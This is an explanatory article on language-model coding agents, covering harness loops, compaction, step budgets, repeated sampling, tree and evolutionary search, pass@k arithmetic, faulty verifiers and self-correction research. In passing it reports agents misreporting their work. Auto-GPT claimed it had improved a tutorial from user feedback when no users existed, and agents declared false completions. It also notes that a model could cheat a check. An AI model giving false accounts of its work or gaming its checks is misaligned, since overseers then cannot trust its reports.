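# Language-model agents that search, retry and correct themselves: where they succeed, where they loop, and how people supervise them

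## What is a language-model agent, and how does it work through a task?

A language-model agent is a computer program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to work at a task over many steps. It runs a command or opens a file, reads the result and uses it to choose the next action, sometimes hundreds of times before it stops, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Much of the research concerns agents that write and repair software, where a program can test the result.

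Retrying makes agents useful because the error message from a failed attempt often contains the information the next attempt needs. But an agent, unlike a chatbot, can also fail by continuing to retry, at its owner's expense, long after retrying has stopped helping.

### The model and the software around it

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. It cannot open a file. The software that does this on its behalf is the harness, also called a scaffold: it runs the actions that the model asks for, assembles the text that the model sees, and decides when the run ends. *Claude Code*, a popular programming tool, is a harness in this sense, and Claude is the model inside it, a distinction that *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) takes from the product's own documentation. (Confusingly, engineers also use "harness" for the software that runs a benchmark. That kind wraps a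 whole agent in order to score it.)

The evidence on how much the harness matters is mixed. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven coding harnesses. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of Python and a single tool, the command line. Its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, fall in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, although the comparison mixes different models and dates. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a result that suggests the harness does matter. On the benchmark SWE-Bench Mobile, the model Claude Opus 4.5 solved one of 50 tasks (2%) in the harness OpenCode and six (12%) in Cursor. These counts are small, so the sixfold ratio is only a rough estimate. When a model is tested as an agent, its score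 always reflects the harness as well.

### One turn of the cycle

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes how the company's coding agent runs this cycle. The harness first collects standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on the working directory, and the user's request, and sends them to the model as text. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do one thing, such as run a command. If the reply is a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the call and its output to the text, and sends all of the text back to the model. The cycle ends when the model replies with a message without another tool call.

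An agent usually stops when the model stops calling tools. This is a weak stopping rule because it doesn't check whether the task is done.

Most current agents follow a pattern that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, set down in symbols. An observation, oₜ, is what the environment returns, for instance the output of a command. An action, aₜ, is what the agent does at step t. The context, cₜ, is everything the model has in front of it when it chooses:

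cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The model picks its action with probability π(aₜ | cₜ), so the choice depends on the context and on nothing else. The environment then answers with a new observation, and the context grows by one pair:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

ReAct, whose name joins "reasoning" and "acting", introduced the idea of counting a written thought as an action. A thought changes nothing in the outside world, so it brings back no observation. It is added to the context and shapes every later choice. This update is written cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), where cₜ is the context and âₜ is the thought. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best version with thoughts completed 71% of the games and the best version without them completed 45%. Yao and colleagues noticed that the agents without thoughts failed to break goals into parts or lost track of the current state of the game.

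The record gets long because each step only adds to it. Codex resends the whole record at each step, so the total amount of text sent grows with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), the record holds 80,000 tokens after 80 steps, but the harness has sent about 3.2 million. Bolin explains that caching avoids most of the repeated computation, since each prompt begins with an exact copy of the one before. But caching doesn't stop the record from outgrowing the context window, which is the most text a model can handle in one call.

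When a run gets near that limit, the harness replaces the older record with a summary, which is called compaction. In Claude Code, the model writes the summary. It keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs, drops redundant tool output, and continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later. For example, if the summary omits that a fix has already failed, and the agent has kept no notes in a file, it chooses its next step without knowing about the failure. Delaying compaction also causes problems, because models recall information less accurately as the context fills up.

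### A small repair, and three ways it could go wrong

Suppose a program has a function that reads dates only in the format "2026-12-31". A programmer adds three tests, which require the function to read "2026/12/31", "31/12/2026" and "31 Dec 2026" as the same day, and asks an agent to make them pass.

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | The three new tests fail |
| 2 | Open the file | The function splits the text at hyphens and takes the pieces as year, month, day |
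| 3 | Edit: turn slashes into hyphens first | The file is saved |
| 4 | Run the tests | "2026/12/31" passes; "31/12/2026" fails with the error "day is out of range for month"; "31 Dec 2026" still fails |
| 5 | Edit: try a list of date formats until one fits | The file is saved |
| 6 | Run the tests | All tests pass, old and new |
| 7 | Write a closing message, with no tool call | The harness ends the run |

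The first fix was wrong, but it helped the agent find the second one. The error at step 4 shows that the function treated 31 as the year and 2026 as the day.

After step 4, the agent could instead have made the same edit again or rerun the tests without changing anything. The file would have stayed the same, so the tests would have produced the same output and added only a duplicate to the context. An agent that repeats itself this way is in a loop. The agent also runs the same test command at steps 1, 4 and 6, but the file changed between those runs, so counting repeated commands would wrongly flag this run as a loop.

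The agent could also have stopped too early. At step 4, with only one of three tests passing, the model might have written a closing message saying the date parser was fixed, and an ordinary harness would have accepted it. Some harnesses guard against this error, called a false completion. Hermes, one of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied, rejects a closing message if the agent has changed code and not checked it since.

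Agents can also fail to recognize that they have finished. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), researchers waited until a coding agent's own test first passed, then asked whether it would submit its work now. Across 439 such cases, the agent said yes only 6–7% of the time. When it chose to continue, the code already passed the researchers' scoring tests in 61–72% of cases. In the remaining cases, roughly a third, there was still something to fix, so the extra checking was not always wasted.

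The agent could also have needed a person's help. The three tests don't establish whether "03/04/2026" means 3 April or 4 March, and the rest of the project may not either. If so, only someone who knows where the dates come from can settle it. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* has developers test whether an agent asks a clarifying question instead of guessing when a request is underspecified. Other obstacles are plainer, such as a test that needs a password the agent does not have. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested coding agents on barriers that persisted whatever the agents did. In 98.6% of these runs the agent gathered enough evidence of the barrier, yet in 33.5% it used up its budget of 80 steps. A person watching could have interrupted the agent (stopped it mid-run) and either supplied what was missing or called off the task.

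Budgets like these stop an agent when the usual stopping rule does not. SuperCoder, the coding agent in *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), ends its run when the model makes no tool call, when it has used its allotted turns, or after 30 minutes. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) limited mini-SWE-agent to 120 commands, $5 and 2,400 seconds, and added a running count of commands to every observation. Without the count, agents tended to use up the whole budget exploring and submit nothing. An agent with no limits can become what *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) calls an "unattended runaway", which loops on a problem it cannot solve until the money runs out. A budget limits the damage, but it cuts off slow agents as well as stuck ones.

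### Clear and vague goals, visible and hidden tests

The date repair had a clear criterion for success, which was that the tests pass. An automatic test of whether a task is done is called a check, or verifier. Another example is a proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. A numerical score, such as a program's running time, shows whether the latest change helped, but it shows whether the task is done only if someone has set a target.

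Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that experts may disagree about whether a piece of research is comprehensive, which makes "Write a comprehensive market report" a vague criterion. As a rule of thumb, it proposes that two experts working independently should reach the same pass-or-fail verdict on a good test task. The guide also distinguishes what an agent reports from what it has done. A travel agent may report that it has booked a flight, but it has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the airline's database.

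A clear check can still be unfair. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, found a task that asks for a script without specifying where to save it. The tests look in one particular place, so an agent can follow all the instructions and still fail.

The agent can run visible tests, read the errors and adjust its code, as in steps 4 to 6. Hidden tests are used only for scoring, to catch work that fits only the visible cases. The date example shows how easily this happens without any intent to cheat. Suppose the list of formats at step 5 puts month-first before day-first. "31/12/2026" is not a valid month-first date, so the function moves on to the day-first format and the visible test passes. But the function would parse "03/04/2026" as 4 March, and so fail a hidden test whose correct answer is 3 April.

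Some benchmarks hide the success check from the agent entirely. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents write programs to control a robot. An agent ends its attempt by submitting a report and a yes-or-no claim of success, and it never learns whether it succeeded. The benchmark records the claim separately from the outcome, so researchers can measure how well agents judge their own work.

### From ReAct to the coding agents of 2026

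Agents have gotten stuck since the pattern was introduced in the ReAct experiments of 2022. These experiments used PaLM-540B, a Google model, which could answer trivia questions by searching Wikipedia, looking up a phrase on the page, and finishing with an answer. Yao and colleagues read a sample of runs by hand and classified 47% of the failures as reasoning errors. This category included a frequent pattern in which the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and could not break out of the loop. They suspected this happened because the model always chose the likeliest next word. They also limited runs to seven steps on one set of questions and five on another, because they had found that more steps did not help.

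The first agents to reach a wide public came a few months later. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. The user typed in a role and some goals, and the program drew up its own list of subtasks and started on them. BabyAGI, by the investor Yohei Nakajima, used the same idea with simpler code. According to Fortune (2023), Nakajima had wanted an autonomous startup founder, but his original version wrote down tasks without carrying them out.

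Auto-GPT and BabyAGI both became notorious for making no progress. Avram Piltch tried them for Tom's Hardware that April and found that BabyAGI kept running and repeating steps until he pressed Ctrl+C. He asked it for five Windows tutorials. It wrote the first, changed the list, and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps before. Auto-GPT wrote that it would test a tutorial on a group of users, and about ten seconds later it wrote that it had made improvements based on their feedback, although there were no users.

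The models of 2023 were weak by present standards, and the agents' goals probably made their work harder. BabyAGI's default objective was to solve world hunger, and it had no command it could run to test whether it had succeeded. Coding tasks can be checked this way. The benchmark SWE-bench paired real bug reports with tests of whether a repair worked, and SWE-agent gave models tools designed for viewing and editing files. Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to over 80% within a single year.

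By mid-2026 the large AI companies were selling coding agents as major products, and harness design had become a named discipline. The basic cycle has changed very little. Nine of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues analyzed run some version of act, observe and repeat. The harnesses differ a good deal in how they handle an agent that is stuck in a loop. OpenHands checks for five patterns that indicate an agent is stuck, while the developers of Pi deliberately left out both stuck detection and any cap on the number of turns.

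## How do agents search for a solution, and when do more attempts help?

An agent that acts, observes and repeats follows a single path through a task, so a bad early choice can spoil everything after it. A harness can reduce this risk by trying alternatives. It can run the whole task several times, have the model revise one attempt, return to an earlier step and take a different one, or keep a stock of programs and improve the best of them. These methods differ mainly in how much each reuses from earlier attempts. All of them need a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, and if it is unreliable, it limits how much extra attempts can achieve.

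### Fresh attempts and revised ones

The simplest method, which researchers call repeated sampling or best-of-N, starts again from the same place each time. For the date parser, a harness could make ten copies of the original project, let an agent work on each copy without seeing the others, run the tests on all ten results, and submit one that passes. The runs differ because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

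*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed that repeated sampling could greatly improve a weak model's results. The paper tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench's real bug reports, and counted a complete run with all its tool calls as one attempt. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per bug, at least one fix passed the tests for 56% of them, while the best system of the time fixed 43% in a single attempt. Retrying a cheap model could also save money. Five attempts per bug with DeepSeek fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39. These models are now obsolete, and current agents fix most such bugs on the first attempt, so retries have fewer failures left to correct.

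When an agent revises, it continues from an earlier attempt instead of discarding it. The agent in the date example did this after its first fix failed. But revising can also carry forward a wrong approach, and old edits and messages can interfere with later attempts.

If the budget is fixed, more attempts means shorter ones. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, work out the trade-off. Let F(t) be the probability that an attempt has succeeded by step t. One uninterrupted attempt with a budget of B steps succeeds with probability F(B). If the harness instead cuts each attempt off after c steps, and c divides B exactly, it can make q = B/c attempts, and the probability that one of them succeeds is

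1 − (1 − F(c))^q

Suppose the budget is 80 steps and an 80-step attempt succeeds half the time. If a 20-step attempt succeeds 20% of the time, at least one of four succeeds 59% of the time, which is better than the long attempt. But if the task usually needs more than 20 steps, so that a short attempt succeeds only 5% of the time, at least one of four succeeds 19% of the time.

Jain and Vedam prove that no cutoff for restarting an unfinished attempt is best for every task. In their experiments with mini-SWE-agent on 19 bug reports, restarting after 16 of 30 model calls appeared to raise one model's success rate by 2.3 percentage points, but the gain came from a single failed attempt on one task. Restarting lowered a second model's success rate by 42.3 points.

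### Searching a tree of steps

Starting over discards an attempt's good early steps along with its bad later ones. Tree search keeps the good steps by trying several continuations from each partial solution and putting more effort into those that look promising.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, tested this on the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a player can start with 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

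At each of these three steps, GPT-4 proposed several equations for every partial solution. It then rated each proposal three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", according to whether the remaining numbers could still reach 24. The software kept only the five best proposals.

This procedure solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games. GPT-4 solved 4% when it wrote out its reasoning once from start to finish. Even with 100 such tries per game and a perfect check to pick out any correct answer, it solved 49%. When it instead gave a direct answer and revised it up to ten times, and was told each time whether the answer was right, it solved 27%.

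Early errors explain much of the difference. About 60% of the single tries had already failed after the first equation, because no sequence of later steps could reach 24. Each new attempt again relies on luck to find a workable first equation, whereas tree search compares several before moving on to the second.

In breadth-first search, the software keeps the best few partial solutions at each level. In depth-first search, it follows the most promising branch until that branch finishes or its rating falls too low. It then backtracks, returning to the previous branching point to try the next option.

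The Game of 24 involves no tools. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, extended tree search to agents that act and read observations. Each point in their tree holds the record of actions and observations so far. Their method, LATS, repeats six operations:

1. Selection: starting from the root, the software picks one branch at each level until it reaches a point with no branches yet.
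2. Expansion: the model proposes several actions there, and the environment returns an observation for each.
3. Evaluation: the model scores each new point for progress. The software combines this score with a measure of how often the model proposed the same action.
4. Simulation: the agent continues from a promising point until the attempt ends.
5. Backpropagation: the software uses the result to update the value of every point along the path.
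6. Reflection: if the attempt failed, the model writes a note on what went wrong, which goes into the context of later attempts.

The selection rule must balance branches that have done well against branches that the agent has hardly tried. LATS picks the branch s with the highest value of

UCT(s) = V(s) + w √(ln N(parent) / N(s))

Here V(s) is the average result from that branch, N(s) and N(parent) are the numbers of visits to the branch and to the point above it, and w sets how much exploration counts. Suppose w = 1 and the software has visited the parent ten times. A branch with an average of 0.6 over eight visits gets 0.6 + 0.54 = 1.14. A branch with an average of 0.4 over two visits gets 0.4 + 1.07 = 1.47, so the software tries the second branch next despite its lower average, because it has had fewer visits.

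With GPT-4, LATS set a record at the time by solving 92.7% of HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. With GPT-3.5, it scored twice as high as ReAct on HotPotQA, a set of trivia questions that each require several facts.

Tree search requires the ability to return to earlier states. Zhou and colleagues point out that this is easy for many language tasks, since the software only has to paste in the earlier text. If an agent has edited files, those must be restored too, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

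Tree search also depends on the intermediate scores. *ML-Tool-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of agents that build machine-learning models, warns that the values LATS assigns can be noisy, and that inconsistent scoring may limit how far ahead it can usefully plan. Branching only occasionally can reduce the cost of search. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) trains a small model to pick out the steps of a coding run where alternatives are worth comparing, and to rank those alternatives. Comparing alternatives at 3.43% of steps raised the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.7 from 75.47% to 77.20%, at 1.09 times the cost. Comparing them at every step cost much more and did not help consistently.

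### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

Evolutionary search keeps a collection of complete programs, has a language model change some of them, scores the results and uses the better ones as starting points for further changes. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that used this method to improve on the best known results for several problems. FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from the model.

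*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to FunSearch that can change whole files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples. One of its tasks was to find a faster way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square grids of 16 numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of single numbers, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. Each multiplication saved matters because software can multiply large matrices by splitting them into small ones.

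People supplied two things before the search began. One was a starting program, with markers around the parts that AlphaEvolve could change. In this case the program was a standard optimization routine that looked for multiplication methods. The other was a scoring function. One cycle then ran as follows:

1. The harness drew a parent program from its database, along with other programs to serve as inspiration.
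2. It wrote a prompt containing these programs, their scores and instructions for proposing a change.
3. A Gemini model replied with an edit, which gave the exact lines to remove and the lines to put in their place. Edits in this search added random noise, for example, or a penalty that pushed the numbers in a method toward whole numbers and halves.
4. The harness applied the edit to the parent, which produced a child program.
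5. The evaluator ran the child from several random starting points. It recorded the smallest number of multiplications the child achieved and how often it achieved it. It also rounded the numbers in each method to the nearest whole or half, so that only an exact method could score.
6. The harness stored the child and its scores in the database, where later cycles could draw on it.

The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the highest-scoring ones, because a program with a lower score may lead to a better one later. The evaluator saves time by running small tests first and dropping programs that fail them.

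The search found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years on the 49 that Strassen's algorithm needs in this setting. The search program was changed in 15 successive edits. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

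### What later systems added

Several groups have since built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve among them. ShinkaEvolve is designed to use fewer samples by rejecting programs too similar to earlier ones. *CodeEvolve* (2025) evolves separate populations, called islands, and matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Google has also turned AlphaEvolve into a product, and its engineer Tamulevičius announced that any Google Cloud customer could use it.

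A larger change is to train the model during the search. AlphaEvolve changes only the programs and prompts, while TTT-Discover also updates the model's weights as it works on a problem. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) draws this contrast in explaining its own method.

Much of the complexity in evolutionary code search may be unnecessary. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave each method $20 per problem on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system, on four of the nine. A version that also showed the model a random selection of earlier working programs did so on six. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so the exact counts don't mean much, but a large advantage for ShinkaEvolve would probably have shown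 up.

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) reduces evolutionary search to almost its simplest form. Its harness keeps only the best program so far. In each round it prompts the model for many separate edits of that program (512, for example), runs them all, and replaces the program with the best edit if that edit scores at least as well. One test problem was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of the radii is as large as possible. After 14 rounds, or 7,168 edits, the method reached a sum of 2.63598, slightly better than AlphaEvolve's 2.63586 and every other published result. It also narrowly beat AlphaEvolve on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though TTT-Discover beat both. It did worse than AlphaEvolve on a problem about sums and differences of sets, scoring 1.110 against 1.158.

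Beck and colleagues also tried training the model on the circle problem. This often raised the programs' average score but lowered the best score. Only the best program counts in a search for a record, so training that makes a model more reliable can make it worse at discovery. Their training method was much simpler than TTT-Discover's, so the result doesn't show that training during search never helps.

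How people set up the problem seems to matter more than which search method they choose. In one of the nine problems that Gideoni and colleagues studied, the goal is to find the smallest possible value of a quantity from Fourier analysis. AlphaEvolve's search had lowered the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, all three methods they compared reached 0.3482. Hints also matter. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result for the circles in all three runs with a prompt full of expert advice, and in one of three runs without that advice.

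Search therefore still depends on prior human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months refining their goals and finding constraints they had not written into the score.

### Several agents at once

A harness can also run several agents in parallel, either dividing a task among them or giving them all the same task. Dividing the task saves time, but every part must succeed. If five agents each complete their part with probability 0.9, and failures are independent, the whole task succeeds 59% of the time. When all five attempt the same task, one success is enough if a check can identify it.

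Duplicating work helps less when the agents fail on the same tasks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that giving some of the attempts to a second model improves the odds of success only if that model does better on the tasks the first one still fails. Two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, mostly failed on the same problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, and their success rates across the problems had a correlation of 0.80. Mixing the two added 1.6 percentage points, compared with the roughly 5 it would have added if their failures had been unrelated.

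Complete agents also overlap in which problems they fail to solve. Iyengar examined the results of 175 systems on the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. Twenty-six of the reports were solved by none of the systems, and 67, including those 26, were each solved by fewer than 5%.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success, known as pass@k, is therefore

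pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The first attempt adds 20 percentage points to that total and the tenth adds only 2.7, because by then the task is usually solved. If the chance per attempt is 1%, ten attempts produce a success less than 10% of the time, and reaching 95% takes 299 attempts.

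Researchers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from a sample of runs. Brown and colleagues use a standard formula. If c of N runs succeeded, then

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of N. The fraction is the share of groups of k runs that contain no success. If two of ten runs succeeded, then 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no success, so pass@5 is about 78%. To get a benchmark score, researchers average this figure over all the tasks.

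The most important limitation is that p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, varies between tasks, and the average doesn't show this. Suppose p is 0.4 for half the tasks in a benchmark and 0 for the other half. The average is still 0.2, but ten attempts solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second. The overall success rate is therefore just under 50%, rather than the 89% expected if p were 0.2 for every task, and more attempts can't raise it above 50%.

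On real benchmarks too, repeated attempts solve fewer problems than the average success rate suggests. In the data that Iyengar analyzed, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts at 128 MATH problems succeeded 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

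*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found a similar spread among 1,087 programming tasks. In repeated runs, the model always solved 379 of them, sometimes solved 570 and never solved 138. Retries are most useful for the 570 tasks it sometimes solved. Some of the 138 may also be solvable, since a few failed runs cannot show that the chance of success is zero. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it will fail ten times in a row about 90% of the time.

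The share of tasks solved can keep rising over thousands of attempts because some tasks have a small but nonzero chance of success on each attempt. Brown and colleagues gave the small model Gemma-2B up to 10,000 tries at each competitive programming problem in the CodeContests dataset. The share of problems with at least one correct solution rose from 0.02% with one try to 7.1% with 10,000. But the Pythia models, which had seen less code in training, solved none of the problems in 10,000 tries.

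The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. This is reasonable for fresh runs of one model on one task, if each starts from a clean copy. It stops being true once an agent revises its own work or sees what earlier attempts left behind. Someone who does not know how hard the task is can't treat the attempts as independent either. Nine failures in a row don't change p, but they are evidence that p is low and that the tenth attempt will probably fail too.

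### When the check accepts wrong answers

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts is correct, even if nobody can tell which one. Without a good way to identify correct answers, the share of tasks for which a correct answer is chosen can be much lower. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers to each MATH problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and for 98.4% of the problems at least one answer was right. Taking the most common answer, or letting another model score the answers, picked a correct one for only about 41%. Going from 100 answers to 10,000 raised that share by less than one percentage point.

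Tests do better than voting, but they let some wrong answers through. Suppose a check accepts every right answer and also accepts wrong answers at rate f. The harness submits the first answer that passes. The probability that this answer is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of being right (p = 0.01) and the check accepts 1% of wrong answers (f = 0.01). In 10,000 attempts, about 100 answers are right, and the check accepts them all. About 9,900 are wrong, and the check accepts 99 of those. Only about half of the accepted answers are correct, even though the check rejects 99% of wrong ones. With p = 0.2, 96% of the accepted answers would be correct. The same faulty check therefore lets through a larger share of wrong answers on hard tasks, which are also the tasks that need the most attempts.

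More attempts do not fix this. They only make it more likely that the harness submits something. With p = f = 0.01:

| Attempts allowed | At least one attempt is right | Harness submits a right answer | Harness submits a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 44% | 43% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 50% | 50% |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on HumanEval. They accepted answers that passed the benchmark's original tests, then ran a much larger set of tests to check which of those answers were correct. Accepted answers from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. As a result, some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries.

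They also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong answer does harm, as buggy code does. When accepting a wrong answer did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined in detail, even though the computing was free. When the harm was great enough, the best choice was to make no attempts.

Answers accepted after many attempts deserve more suspicion. Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted answers were wrong more often as the number of attempts grew. This happens even when attempts are independent, because the easy tasks are usually solved early and mostly hard ones remain. Suppose an attempt is correct with probability p = 0.5 on half the tasks and p = 0.001 on the other half, and a wrong answer passes the check with probability f = 0.01. An answer that passes on the first attempt is 97% likely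 to be correct. If the first pass comes on the twentieth attempt, the task is almost certainly a hard one, and the answer is only about 9% likely to be correct. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked accepted mathematics answers and found the same pattern.

More recently, Iyengar measured f in the formula, the share of wrong answers that pass the check, using HumanEval's original tests. It rose from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, probably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler. This is compatible with what Stroebl and colleagues found, because they measured the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and a strong model gives few wrong answers to begin with. If a model is right 90% of the time and f is 31%, about 3% of its accepted answers are wrong. If a model is right 10% of the time and f is 1.5%, about 12% are wrong. Because f depends on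 both the check and the model, a developer who changes the model has to measure it again. f would rise further if the model cheated the check.

Checks can also reject correct answers. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit that found 28 defects in tests for agents that rebuild defunct software. Of these, 24 made the tests reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could give different verdicts on the same code.

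If a check never accepts a wrong answer, retries can compensate for false rejections, because another right answer may get through. Proof checkers come close to this, which is one reason repeated attempts work so well in formal mathematics. If the check sometimes accepts wrong answers, false rejections also reduce the share of accepted answers that are correct, which limits the accuracy that retries can reach. For example, suppose 1% of attempts are right (p = 0.01) and the check accepts 1% of wrong answers (f = 0.01). If the check also rejected half of the right answers, only about 34% of accepted answers would be correct, down from 50%.

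More checks help only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar studied eight language models that judged answers to MATH-500, another set of competition problems. A third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight models, so a majority vote over nine judgments did no better than a single judgment. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine judgments added 4.8 percentage points when the judges had 64 answers to choose from.

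Checking an agent's work can lower its success rate when it has only one attempt. Iyengar examined a coding agent that fixed 32.5% of bugs. Discarding the fixes that a language model flagged as doubtful cut this to 25.1%, because some of those fixes were correct and the agent couldn't try again. A strict filter became worthwhile when the agent had four or more attempts.

Once the check accepts an answer, more attempts at the same task cannot raise the chance that the submitted answer is right. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, harnesses that stopped at that point matched the success rate of a fixed plan while spending 5–25% less. Spending the savings on unsolved problems raised the success rate by only about half a percentage point, because the models never solved most of those problems, however many attempts they had.

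## When can an agent correct its own mistakes?

To correct a mistake, an agent has to detect it, locate it and repair it. In the date-parser example, a failing test and its error message revealed the mistake and largely located it, so the model only had to write a better edit. Without a test for that format, the model would have had to review its work unprompted and find the error by reading the code. Models are generally better at repairing errors than at finding them, so how well an agent corrects itself depends heavily on the feedback it gets.

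### With and without outside feedback

*Reflexion* (March 2023) used outside feedback. After a failed attempt, the model turned the result, which could be as little as "pass" or "fail", into a written lesson, and the harness put that lesson in the context of the next attempt. Success on the household game ALFWorld rose by 22 percentage points over 12 rounds. In *Self-Refine* (March 2023), one model wrote an answer, criticized it and rewrote it without outside feedback, using a separate prompt for each step.

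Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, objected that much of the reported success came from outside help. They defined intrinsic self-correction as revision guided only by the model's own judgment. In the question-answering experiments on Reflexion and a similar method, the software compared each answer with the answer key and stopped asking for revisions once the answer was right. With this help, GPT-4's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without it, two rounds of review lowered the score to 89.0%. GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key and fell to 41.8% without it.

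Simple arithmetic explains why review can do harm. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, r the chance that a review repairs a wrong answer, and d the chance that it damages a right one. The accuracy after the review is

a + (1 − a)r − ad

Self-correction improves accuracy only if r/d is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the initial accuracy, r is the chance that the model repairs a wrong answer, and d is the chance that it damages a right one. At 95.5% accuracy there are about 21 right answers for every wrong one, so the model must be more than 21 times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to damage a right one. If the model uses an answer key to revise only wrong answers, d is zero. Accuracy then cannot fall, however poor the model's judgment, and on a multiple-choice question the model can gain just by trying another option.

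Huang and colleagues also questioned the comparisons behind some reported gains. When they put the full requirements for a writing task from *Self-Refine* in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. They also tested a method in which copies of a model debate their answers. With nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

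### Finding an error and fixing it

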